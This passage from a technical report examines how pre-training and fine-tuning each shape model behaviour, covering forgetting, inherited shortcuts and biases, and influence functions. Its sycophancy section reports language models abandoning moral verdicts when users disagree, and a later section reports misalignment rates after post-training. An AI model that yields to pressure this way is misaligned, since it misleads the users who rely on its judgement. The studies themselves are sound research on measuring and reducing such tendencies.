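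‖x_ft − x_base‖ / (‖x_base‖ + ‖x_ft − x_base‖)

In the small example, this gives 4 / (3 + 4), or 57%. The researchers also tested this measure and found that it sometimes moves in the opposite direction to theirs. They gave Llama 2 7B a series of questions, each answered "No", and then a harmless question. As they added examples, the difference between the final states at first shrank, while the Tuning Contribution rose. They interpret this as more activity inside the fine-tuned model that doesn't reach the output. That may help someone studying the model's internals, but a company that wants to explain a prediction needs to know what reached the output.

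Both measures also ignore direction. Suppose the starting state is zero, P = (3, 4), D = (0, 1), and the model answers "negative" whenever the second number in the final state is above 4.5. The fine-tuning component, D, makes up only a sixth of the two components' combined length, but removing it would lower the second number from 5 to 4 and change the answer. If the answer depended only on the first number, removing D would have no effect.

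A company could get a more direct answer by lowering α from 1 to 0. The formula gives the fine-tuned model at α = 1 and exactly the base model at α = 0, so each step shows how the prediction depends on what fine-tuning changed. For the film classifier, the company would have to keep the fine-tuned head throughout, and that head may not suit the base model's representation. If "lacklustre" were still classified as negative at α = 0, the base model's representation would be enough for the head to classify the word correctly.

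### Why probes find so little loss

Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning discards a large share of the pre-trained model's interactions, whereas probing studies found that fine-tuned BERT kept nearly all of its grammatical information. These findings may be compatible because probes measure what information is available, while interactions measure how words affect a classifier's output, which is closer to measuring what the model uses in a task.

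Suppose the base model represents both disapproval and formality. A head on the frozen model gives disapproval a weight of 1 and formality a weight of 0.5, because formal reviews in the training data happen to be more negative. Fine-tuning changes the weights to 2 and 0. Every effect that reached the output through formality now counts as discarded, but a probe for formality works as well as before. The company could check for this by training a probe on the fine-tuned model for a property behind a discarded interaction. If the probe still works, fine-tuning changed how the classifier uses the property but left the information available.

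The studies also look at different kinds of information. The probes test for properties, such as parts of speech, that researchers chose because they matter in language generally. The interactions include every combination of the selected words, meaningful or not. If many of the complex interactions are noise, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, a model could lose them without losing anything a linguist would think to probe.

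Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked whether the same models still used what they had learned in pre-training and whether it was still available to them. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that left out three of the six. The share of left-out expansions in the models' output soon fell from about half to almost zero. But when a left-out expansion appeared in the input, the models still represented it much like the ones that were kept and predicted what followed almost as well as possible. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

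The two changes seem to have different causes. While the output still contains deleted expansions, the gradient points in much the same direction at each step, so the weights move a distance proportional to the learning rate η times the number of steps t. Once the output has adapted, the remaining updates are mostly random, and the distance grows only as η√t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time it takes to suppress a behaviour and quadruple the time it takes to lose the representation. Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates. Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the loss of the representation, while weight decay could make it happen sooner.

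A small model trained on English and French behaved similarly. During fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representation of French text began to deteriorate only after about step 100. The model recovered French at once if French returned to the training data before that deterioration began, but relearned it much less easily afterward. In two Qwen coding models, which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned to use particular formatting styles, the same separation appeared only in some cases.

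These results fit Jain and colleagues' finding that probes could still detect old abilities after fine-tuning, and may explain why the number of updates mattered so much in some of the BERT studies. A probe may detect the information intact soon after a behaviour disappears, but not after much longer training. However, Luo and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning on a narrower version of the pre-training data, so the timing could differ for a classifier that learns a new task.

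## Shortcuts and biases that come from pre-training

A fine-tuned model can inherit faults from its base model along with useful knowledge. One such fault is the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gives a correct answer for an irrelevant reason. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Similarly, an X-ray classifier might recognise a disease by the label that one hospital prints on its images. If the base model makes such labels stand out, every classifier built on it may learn the same shortcut.

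### Explaining why a backbone finds two images similar

Without a head, a backbone has no class score for input attribution to explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead explain why a backbone represents two images as similar. They measure similarity as the dot product of the two representations:

f(x) · f(x′) = f₁(x) f₁(x′) + f₂(x) f₂(x′) + …

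The method they use, BiLRP, divides this number among pairs of features, one from each image. It applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to every number in the two representations, then multiplies the results and adds them up:

R(i, j) = Σ_k R_i[f_k(x)] · R_j[f_k(x′)]

R_i[f_k(x)] is the part of f_k(x) that LRP assigns to feature i of the first image, and R_j[f_k(x′)] is the part of f_k(x′) that it assigns to feature j of the second.

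Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the first responding to printed text and the second to cloudy areas in the lungs. Two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If LRP traces the first number to a printed label in each image, the labels account for 6 of the 7 and the lungs for 1. Even if both images show the disease, the backbone's similarity score comes mainly from the labels.

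BiLRP needs no task labels because it explains only the backbone. A person still has to choose which pairs to examine and decide whether the highlighted features are irrelevant.

Similarities also affect predictions. The score of a linear support vector machine, the classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues trained on X-rays, is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

z(x) = α₁ f(x₁) · f(x) + α₂ f(x₂) · f(x) + … + b

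If those similarities depend on printed text, the score can depend on it too. But the weights α come from the task's labels, so training can make some of these effects cancel.

### X-rays, trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captioned radiology images. They simulated the early pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available. They took 342 COVID-positive and 193 negative images from a GitHub collection, and added 2,597 negative images taken by 2015 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

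The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It wrongly reported COVID-19 for 14% of the negative test images. All of these errors were on images from GitHub, where the false positive rate was 40%, compared with 0% for the NIH images. The GitHub images came from many sources, so they are more like what a hospital would encounter.

BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive images to text-like markings that appeared on both. LRP heat maps were consistent with this, showing that the classifier used some markings as evidence for COVID-19 and others, in the upper right corner, as evidence against it. The classifier often mistook negative GitHub images for positive ones because their markings differed from those on the NIH images, which made up most of the negative training data.

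The 40% figure is imprecise because the test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, of which the classifier got 10 wrong. That result is compatible with a true error rate from about 23% to 59%.

The main cause of the false alarms may be the classifier's own training data rather than pre-training. Every positive training image came from GitHub and 94% of the negative ones came from the NIH, so a classifier on any backbone could learn to solve most of the task by telling the two sources apart. BiLRP shows that PubMedCLIP makes the markings easy to use, but the researchers did not repeat the X-ray experiment with another backbone, so their results don't show how many of the false alarms a different pre-training would have prevented.

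Their tests on everyday photographs do compare backbones. They trained linear heads to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, using CLIP, two networks pre-trained on images without labels (SimCLR and Barlow Twins), and a network pre-trained on labelled images. For CLIP, BiLRP highlighted a logo in the corner of pictures of garbage trucks. For pictures of people holding fish, all three backbones trained without class labels responded to the person and largely ignored the fish. The researchers then added the logo to every truck picture, and tested the fish classifiers separately on pictures with and without people. These are the accuracies, in percent:

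| Backbone | Trucks | Trucks with logo added | Fish | Fish, people present | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Labelled images | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing because the pictures were the same except for the logo, and only CLIP's accuracy fell by more than a percentage point. In more than half of its errors on the altered pictures, CLIP misclassified a truck as a garbage truck.

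The fish result is less conclusive because only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present. SimCLR did equally badly with and without people, so its low score isn't specific to pictures with people. However, the kinds of error do support the researchers' account. When people were present, over 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were guesses of one of the six fish that people most often hold in the training pictures, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

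Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the pre-training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other two, so the comparison doesn't fully separate method from data.

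The researchers then repaired CLIP itself by removing the early-layer feature maps (grids of activations) that responded most to text. Removing five maps raised accuracy on trucks with the logo from 80.5% to 85.0% without lowering it on the original pictures. Removing 20 reduced accuracy on both sets of pictures to 81.2%. Repairing the backbone can help every classifier built on it, but the researchers did not try this on the X-rays. This repair would probably harm a classifier that needs to read text, for instance to identify road signs.

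These figures come from the 2024 preprint. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where many of the researchers work, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a bias can survive fine-tuning. For an example with input x and label y, the gradient of the usual loss is

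(σ(w · x) − y) x

where w contains the classifier's weights. Every update is therefore a multiple of some training input. Suppose the bias is a strong response to a direction v, and none of the fine-tuning inputs has any component along v. Then v · x = 0 for all of them, and w · v keeps its pre-trained value however long fine-tuning lasts.

The same argument applies to "lacklustre". If the film classifier had one weight for each word, fine-tuning on reviews without "lacklustre" would leave that word's weight as pre-training had set it. It would also leave in place any unjustified negative weight for a nationality that the reviews never mention. In a real network, many inputs share the same weights, so training on one word can change the response to another, and the argument holds only approximately.

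To test whether fine-tuned models keep shortcuts from pre-training, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They pre-trained one network on the altered pictures and another on the originals, then fine-tuned both on datasets without the square. They then added the square to test images that the networks had classified correctly and counted how many the networks now got wrong. The network that had seen the square in pre-training made more of these errors on all the new tasks. The effect was larger with a frozen backbone than with full fine-tuning. It did not grow steadily with the number of altered pictures, and altering even a small share of them was enough to produce it.

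Because only the pre-training data differed, this experiment shows directly that the bias came from pre-training. The researchers also added the square to fine-tuning images of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but some of it remained with a frozen backbone.

More natural biases also persisted after fine-tuning. In one experiment, people appeared in every pre-training picture of dogs but in none of cats. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the network still responded strongly to them. In another, the pre-training data contained too many old men and young women. The network still associated men with old age after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women. With a frozen backbone, it did so even when the new data included both sexes in equal numbers.

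The researchers also looked for biases that nobody had planted. Ordinary ImageNet networks associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls. Networks fine-tuned from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, still changed their predictions when the researchers pasted that shape onto the pictures. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 hardly changed theirs.

Fine-tuning data can often correct an inherited bias if it covers the relevant feature. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that relatively small changes to the fine-tuning data were enough to correct such biases in image models, often with little loss of performance. The result also depends on the pre-trained model. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that two models pre-trained on very large datasets kept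 most of their gender associations, while the smaller ResNet18 mostly took on those of the new data.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

A developer can correct a bias in the fine-tuning data only after discovering it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people discover such biases. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs. In one class of the training images, they added a hospital tag or stripes, or blurred the background. They counted a model as faulty if making the same change to images it had assigned to other classes caused it to reassign more than 85% of them to the altered class.

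When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, maps from three of the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67 for similarity to a perfect map of the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models, which did not rely on the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.56, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model depends on it. The methods were poor at revealing blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

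For images without the tag, the same three methods produced maps for the faulty and normal models with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. The fault did change the maps, but they could not highlight a tag that wasn't in the image. A developer also rarely has a normal version of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Even so, a measurable difference may not help a person who doesn't know what to look for.

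Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, a ranking of influential training examples, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses in advance. Among people who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating for faulty models was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. The median was 2 only among people who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores.

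Inherited shortcuts are probably harder to find than those in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, where the signal was present in the model's own training images. In Salman and colleagues' first experiment, no fine-tuning image contained the yellow square, so a developer could have inspected heat maps for all of them without seeing it. A ranking of influential fine-tuning examples wouldn't have revealed it either. BiLRP can reveal a shortcut before anyone trains a head, but it can highlight only features that occur in the chosen images. A developer who suspects an inherited shortcut therefore has to test features from the pre-training data, as Salman and colleagues did with tennis balls.

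### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Researchers have also tried to determine which training stage causes broader tendencies in language models. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets between OLMo and T5, a method they call cross-tuning. The datasets were Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and assistants. The researchers trained each combination of base model and dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models.

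They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose a percentage, either directly or after asking whether it intended to choose more than 74%. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two answers and ranges from −1 to 1. Each model's 32 scores form a vector, so they could check whether vectors were more similar among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data.

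One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the other group. The average over all models is close to 0 when the groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
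|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| An algorithm that looks for two groups | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of the biases. However, 0.104 is close to zero. On average, the vectors of models with different bases were only 12% further apart than those of models with the same base, and the figure for different instruction datasets was 4%.

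Comparing a base model's answers with those of its fine-tuned version can be misleading about the source of a bias. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base models scored close to zero, with 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After fine-tuning on their original datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The direction of the bias followed the base model, but the comparison would suggest that it came from the instruction data, because the base models' own answers hardly showed it.

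Besides the difference in architecture between OLMo and T5, the study is limited by its use of LoRA, which may restrict how much the instruction data can change the models. The researchers used fairly large LoRA updates, with ranks from 64 to 512, and checked that the models made at least 85% of the original fine-tuned models' gains on a broad knowledge test.

A second comparison partly addresses both objections. It used versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or another set of conversations. The two base models have similar architectures and about 7 billion parameters each, and their fine-tuned versions again grouped by base model. But the comparison included only six fine-tuned models, and their developers had not trained them under controlled conditions.

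Random variation was also considerable. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged their models over three seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The results are more reliable for the overall pattern of biases than for any single bias.

### Sycophancy follows the post-training route

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that the base model played a much smaller role when they looked at individual questions. They followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open models from early pre-training to release. In each trial, the model read a person's short account of a moral situation, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark,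 and the model gave a second verdict.

They measured the amount of yielding as

S = P(changes verdict | user disagrees) − P(changes verdict | neutral remark)

averaged over both first verdicts. The neutral remark is needed because models often change the verdict without any pressure. At the end of the first stage of pre-training, OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time.

Most models already yielded to the user before post-training, but the tendency appeared at different stages. In OLMo-3 7B, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction data late in pre-training. K2-Horizon already yielded at its first public checkpoint. Apertus 8B hardly yielded until supervised fine-tuning, which raised S from 0.10 to 0.27. Between base model and release, S changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

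A model's average says little about which questions it will yield on. For each of 240 moral accounts, Huang and Cai measured how much pressure changed the verdict, and called the result the model's item map. They then tried to predict the released model's map from earlier checkpoints and from siblings, meaning models that developers had made from the same base by a different post-training route. Their measure was

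I = 1 − E(unpressured answers + map) / E(unpressured answers)

E is the squared prediction error on accounts not used to fit the prediction. I is 0 if the earlier map adds nothing to a prediction from the same checkpoint's answers without pressure, and 1 if the map removes all the remaining error.

For six released models, the checkpoint after preference optimization scored between 0.85 and 0.98, while the best sibling scored at most 0.44 and the base model at most 0.15. On the peanut account, the chance that Hermes-3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94% in response to disagreement. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

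The high score of the last checkpoint is expected, because a model usually changes little after preference optimization. The comparison with siblings is more informative, because models descended from the same base should share vulnerable questions if the base model determined them, and they mostly don't. The checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning also suggest that post-training determines which questions are vulnerable, since they already scored between 0.39 and 0.89 in the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 families.

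The base models may still contribute something despite their low scores. A model's unpressured answers account for much of the variation in how it reacts to pressure, with a median of 71% on the moral accounts. Huang and Cai remove this part before they compare maps, so they don't count anything that a model inherits through its ordinary opinions. Activations from the base models also improved the predictions, by 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the larger ones. Activations from unrelated models helped a little too, so some of that information was not specific to the base.

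Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model were an exception. The base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of their maps, measured over all kinds of pressure. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning.

The cross-tuning and sycophancy studies are less contradictory than they seem. Itzhak and colleagues compared broad patterns over many biases, and even in their results the base model's advantage shrank when they used scores for single scenarios. Huang and Cai compared reactions to individual questions after longer and more varied post-training. They did not test, as cross-tuning does, whether two different base models would behave alike after identical post-training, in this case by yielding on the same questions. Their results are also compatible with the inherited sycophancy mechanism described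 at the start, because a base model can supply a general tendency to agree while post-training determines when that tendency takes effect.

### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

If a bias comes from the base model, removing it there should also reduce it in the fine-tuned model. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

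To measure bias in the base model, they compared how strongly it associated "she" and "he" with each occupation. In the fine-tuned model, they compared how often it recognised the occupation correctly for women and men, using the pronouns in the original biographies:

share of "she" biographies recognised / share of "he" biographies recognised

Removing gender directions from RoBERTa's embeddings before fine-tuning, by the same kind of subtraction that amnesic probing uses, reduced the bias in the base model but had almost no effect after fine-tuning. Surgeons with "he" biographies were still 1.3 times as likely as those with "she" biographies to have their occupation recognised. Even a network without pre-training had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64.

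The fine-tuning data explained far more than the base model's bias did. When an occupation had 10% more "she" biographies, the ratio was 6.5% higher on average. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the researchers did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio.

The fine-tuning dataset contained over 400,000 biographies, which could teach the model the same stereotypes as its pre-training data. If either source is enough to produce a bias, removing the other changes little. This report doesn't attribute a bias to pre-training if it would have appeared anyway, even if the base model also had it. A company fine-tuning on 2,000 examples can't expect its data to override the base model as easily.

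Pre-training still limited how much changes to the fine-tuning data could reduce bias. Balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation barely changed the bias of the pre-trained model. In the comments task, deleting terms for groups such as religions or sexual orientations seemed to reduce bias only when the model had not been pre-trained. Steed and colleagues suggest that the wording of the biographies can still carry bias after the numbers are balanced. Alternatively, the pre-trained model may connect the remaining words to gender by itself. Reducing bias by correcting the fine-tuning data was harder here than in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments with images.

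### Changing the pre-training data

The most direct way to test whether a behavior comes from pre-training is to change only the pre-training data, and a few researchers have done this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared a model pre-trained on extra text about well-behaved AI with one pre-trained on the ordinary mixture. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the first model had a misalignment rate of 9% and the second 34%. Post-training reduced misalignment in the most misaligned base models but did not erase the differences between the models.

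After post-training, the model that had seen extra text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on the ordinary mixture, though more misaligned than the one that had seen good examples. The paper relates this to earlier evidence that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. It also describes other ways of adding such text that did cause a lasting increase in misalignment. A change in pre-training can therefore persist through post-training without having the effect its content suggests.

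*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that added a gender-reversed copy after every sentence containing a gendered term. This made the corpus 59% larger and stopped the model's gender bias from growing during pre-training. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced the bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from balancing the genders rather than from repetition. The results were similar across several random seeds. The experiment measured bias only during pre-training, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain after fine-tuning.

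In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, across more than 780 checkpoints. One such pair was "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. From early on, models tended to prefer stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in their pre-training text. Post-training changed the overall preference little.

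They also compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training data, and found no simple rule for reducing bias. Removing text from Reddit made gender preferences more balanced on both tests, but moved racial preferences in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter rated highest raised one bias score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

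Some of these differences could be due to chance. Models pre-trained on five mixtures of two corpora scored between 61.0% and 63.5% on one test. Among a separate set of smaller models that differed only in random seed, scores on that test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. If the larger models vary as much, scores from five runs on identical data would typically span about 2 points. The evidence that pre-training establishes these stereotypes is therefore stronger than the evidence about which documents increase or reduce them.

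Other studies, which did not control the pre-training data, also found that post-training leaves such associations largely intact. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Mistral began with very different hidden biases about speakers of African American English, and that preference optimization on several datasets changed these biases little. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) reports more social bias in image models like CLIP when their developers had filtered the training data to improve performance. That study is correlational, so other differences between the models could contribute.

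### Which traits each stage fixes

Pre-training seems to determine a model's general associations, such as stereotypes, and which features it represents most prominently, such as printed text in CLIP. It also strongly influences responses to anything the fine-tuning data leaves out. Fine-tuning has more influence on decisions its data covers in detail, such as assigning occupations after training on hundreds of thousands of biographies. It also has more influence on which questions make an assistant give in.

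The average strength of a tendency often depends on both pre-training and post-training. Post-training raised sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others. It also reduced misalignment, but differences that came from pre-training remained. The type of test matters too. Yahia and colleagues measured which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and an assistant can keep that preference even if post-training has taught it not to express the stereotype in conversation.

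By testing a base model, a company can find stereotypes and shortcuts that models fine-tuned from it may share, but these tests poorly predict the exact questions on which a released assistant will fail. Huang and Cai selected the fifth of their questions on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most. The corresponding list from the model's own checkpoint after preference optimization included 90% of these questions, and the list from another model fine-tuned from the same base included 50%. Random guessing would match 20%.

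## Tracing a prediction to pre-training data

Cross-tuning traces a bias only as far as the base model. The film-review company might also want to know which documents taught its classifier that "lacklustre" is negative. Retraining without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so influence functions use the finished weights to estimate what that retraining would show.

### Influence within one training stage

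Suppose training finds the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) [ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(z_n, θ)]

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where the curvature is low, the weights can move a long way without raising the loss much, so a single example can shift them further.

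Removing z is the same as setting ε = −1/n. For any output m, such as the probability of "negative", the estimated change is therefore

Δm ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

In this section, an influence score is the estimated change in m when z is removed. If m is the loss on a test example, a positive score means z helped. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) uses the opposite sign because it scores the effect of giving z more weight.

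If the company applies this formula to its fine-tuning data, L covers only the 2,000 reviews. A pre-training document has no term in L, so it has no weight to change and gets no score.

One workaround is to calculate the document's gradient at the fine-tuned weights and put it into the formula. But this estimates what would happen if the document were one of the fine-tuning examples. The gradient also can't be calculated for the film classifier, which no longer has an output layer for predicting the next token. Another workaround is to treat the pre-training and fine-tuning data as one dataset. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that this assumes the final weights are optimal for all the data, although fine-tuning may have made the model worse on its pre-training data.

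### Two stages with a frozen backbone

Chen and colleagues derived a version for two training stages. Pre-training on N documents finds backbone weights w and an output layer u that minimise the loss L_pt(w, u). Fine-tuning then freezes w and finds a new head v that minimises L_ft(w, v). Removing a document z from the pre-training data shifts the backbone by

Δw ≈ (1/N) [H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ_pt(z)]_w

where the subscript w means keeping only the part that belongs to the backbone. Fine-tuning on the altered backbone produces a slightly different head. Since the head's gradient is zero both before and after the change,

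H_vv Δv + H_vw Δw = 0, so Δv = −H_vv⁻¹ H_vw Δw

H_vv is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the head, and H_vw measures how a change in the backbone alters the head's gradient. The output changes through both the backbone and the head:

Δm ≈ ∇_w mᵀ Δw + ∇_v mᵀ Δv

For "A lacklustre sequel", the Δw term is the effect of representing the text differently, and the Δv term is the effect of training the head on altered representations of the 2,000 reviews. A document that never mentions "lacklustre" can therefore influence the prediction, for instance by changing how the base model represents "dull".

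### Two stages with full fine-tuning

With full fine-tuning, the pre-trained weights are only a starting point. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum and training reached it, the starting point would make no difference, and no pre-training document would have any influence. Real networks usually end up close to their base models, so Chen and colleagues approximate fine-tuning as if it included a penalty for moving away. In the form that Bao and colleagues later used, fine-tuning minimises

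L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

A new head has no pre-trained value, so the penalty would apply only to the backbone. At the minimum,

∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α (θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0

If removing a document shifts the pre-trained weights by Δθ_pt, the fine-tuned weights must shift so that

(H_ft + αI) Δθ_ft = α Δθ_pt

where I is the identity matrix. Substituting the one-stage estimate for Δθ_pt gives

Δm ≈ (α/N) ∇m(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ_pt(z, θ_pt)

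In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a share α/(h + α) of the shift survives. Pre-training documents therefore have the most influence in directions where the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat. This matches Salman and colleagues' linear classifier, which kept its pre-trained weights in any direction missing from the fine-tuning data.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how much depends on α. Its pre-training data is the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss for a value z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average of the four values, 3. The fine-tuning loss is ½(θ − 5)², which has a curvature of 1. With α = 1, the fine-tuned θ is 4, halfway between 3 and 5.

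Without the 6, the pre-trained value would be 2 and the fine-tuned value 3.5. We can estimate the fine-tuned value without retraining by dividing the gradient of the 6's loss at θ = 3, which is −3, by the number of examples. This gives a shift of −0.75 in the pre-trained value. Fine-tuning halves this shift, so the estimate is 4 − 0.375 = 3.625.

| α | Fine-tuned value | Value without the 6 | Exact change | Estimated change |
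|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| 0.01 | 4.980 | 4.970 | −0.0099 | −0.0074 |

The estimate is too small because the formula assumes a tiny change, but the 6 is a quarter of the data. With millions of documents, this error would disappear. The choice of α is a more serious problem, because lowering it from 1 to 0.01 makes the influence of the 6 about 50 times smaller. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so researchers have to choose α themselves rather than take it from the training set-up.

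### Checking the scores by retraining

Chen and colleagues tested their scores on small image networks. They pre-trained one to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 pictures from the other eight classes. They pre-trained another on the handwritten digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned it on the other six. For each of a number of pre-training images, they retrained without that image and compared the change in test loss with its score.

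| Network | Backbone | Correlation with the measured change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | 0.62 |
| Digits | Frozen | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned, α = 0.01 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.40 means the scores account for 16% of the variation in the measured changes. For the digits, leaving the Hessians out of the formula reduced the correlation from 0.47 to 0.17, so the curvature information improves the scores.

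However, Chen and colleagues continued training from the original weights instead of retraining from scratch, and for the digits they ran only 100 steps per stage. This tests whether the formula predicts a small adjustment near the existing solution, which is easier than predicting the result of a new training run.

The scores were of little use for cleaning data. Removing the 10% of pre-training images with the most harmful scores raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. If the test used all 8,000 standard test images in those eight classes, the gain was about 17 more images classified correctly, which could be due to chance.

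The average size of the scores also fell from 0.22 to 0.15 when fine-tuning used three times as many examples and steps. Scores were larger when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks were similar, averaging 0.055 when fine-tuning repeated the bird and frog task and 0.025 when it used cars and deer. Both patterns are plausible, but the scores are estimates, and the researchers did not confirm the changes by retraining.

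A larger test used ELMo, a language model with 93.6 million parameters, as the frozen backbone of a sentiment classifier for tweets about a Republican debate. Of the 1,000 pre-training sentences scored for their influence on the prediction for a tweet about Jeb Bush cutting taxes in Florida, the one with the largest score was about Gordon Brown's plan to hand over security in five provinces. This could be a real influence unrelated to subject matter, or it could be noise. Each score took 0.94 seconds, so scoring all 30 million sentences in the corpus one at a time would take about 11 months.

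### Scaling up to language models

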